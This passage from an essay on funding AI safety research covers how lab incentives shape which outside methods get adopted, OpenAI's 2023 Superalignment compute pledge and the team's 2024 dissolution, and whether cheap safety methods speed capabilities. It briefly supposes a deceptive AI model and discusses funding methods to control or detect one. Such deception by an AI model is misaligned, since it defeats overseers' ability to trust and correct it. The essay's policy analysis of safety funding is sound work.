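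Apart from Tailwind, none of these is designed to pay for the imaginary probe's $2 million prototype, let alone the $20 million for routine use. Even a Tailwind founder with enough money would need a lab to provide the ten million conversations.

### From an outsider's demonstration to a lab's method

The lab usually pays for the last stage, so it decides which outside ideas get that far. Judging by the methods already in use, labs adopt ideas that take little work to add, like inoculation prompting, or that please customers, like preference learning. Being close to a lab helps but doesn't guarantee adoption. Debate, for example, began at OpenAI but has waited a long time to be adopted.

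A method for controlling a deceptive model may offer a lab none of these advantages until something goes wrong. Suppose such a method costs $20 million to finish and would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which the lab would bear 10%. Finishing it is worthwhile for society, but the lab would spend $20 million to save itself $10 million. A funder who contributed a little over $10 million could change the lab's decision. If the lab would bear 25% of the harm, it would finish the method without help, so the grant would not affect whether the work gets done.

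So a funder should try to find out what a lab would do without outside funding. This is hard because a lab that hopes for a grant has a reason to say it would do nothing. The funder can partly guard against this by checking published evidence about what labs neglect.

A single grant also can't keep paying for a method that adds to the cost of every conversation. The money would be better spent on reducing that cost, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Outside researchers could do much of this work on open-weight models. Before paying for it, the funder could ask a lab what false alarm rate and running cost would justify a trial on real traffic, and who would run the trial. If no lab will answer, the method may still be worth developing so that a regulator could require it later, but the funder shouldn't expect quick adoption.

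### What became of OpenAI's pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing compute to its Superalignment team over four years. This is the best-known case of a lab committing to research without an immediate product. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and sources told Fortune that OpenAI had refused requests from the team for more.

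Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise was for a fixed amount. If a lab's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's compute is 2.5% of the total three years later. The promise also had no public timetable, so nobody outside the company could show that it was behind.

OpenAI has since accepted a compute overhead of roughly 20% for expanded monitoring, another kind of safety work. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with OpenAI's incentives. Monitoring protects systems already in use, whereas the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet and was competing for compute with work that would bring in money sooner.

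One broken promise by one company doesn't prove that labs never pay for long-term work. Anthropic, for example, supports some basic science. But outside funders shouldn't leave a subject to the labs just because a lab has announced a plan for it. They should ask for regular figures on the compute and staff actually used, like Anthropic's estimate for one week in July, and keep some money in reserve in case those figures fall.

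### Whether cheap methods speed up AI

Some people object to helping labs at all, because a method that is cheap and convenient for a lab may also speed up the development of dangerous AI, as preference learning may have done. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. They point out that interpretability could help companies design better models, and that testing for dangerous abilities often involves making a model better at the task. Lower overheads could also lead a lab to release a powerful model sooner.

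One reply is that a lab will usually develop a profitable method anyway, so outside help brings it forward only slightly. This is convincing for small improvements but less so for a rare breakthrough like preference learning, because nobody knows how long the labs would have taken to find it on their own.

Another reply is that a lab may skip an expensive method rather than delay a release to use it. Suppose a method halves the danger from a model, and that one lab in five uses it when it is expensive and four in five when it is cheap. These adoption rates are invented. If the labs are equally dangerous, the expensive version leaves 90% of the total danger and the cheap version leaves 60%. The cheap version would then do more harm than good only if faster releases raised the danger by more than half. The argument fails if the method only appears to work, because labs would release models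 sooner with no real protection.

A funder can also avoid much of the problem by choosing work that does little for a product, such as a detector for deception in rare, high-stakes situations. Labs are less likely to do this work themselves, so the money makes more difference. But the lack of commercial value also makes such a method harder to hand over. It will probably need a regulator's requirement, or a funder willing to share the cost of finishing it. For a regulator who wants labs to do more safety research, spillover is less of a drawback, because in Gan's model it reduces what that research costs customers.
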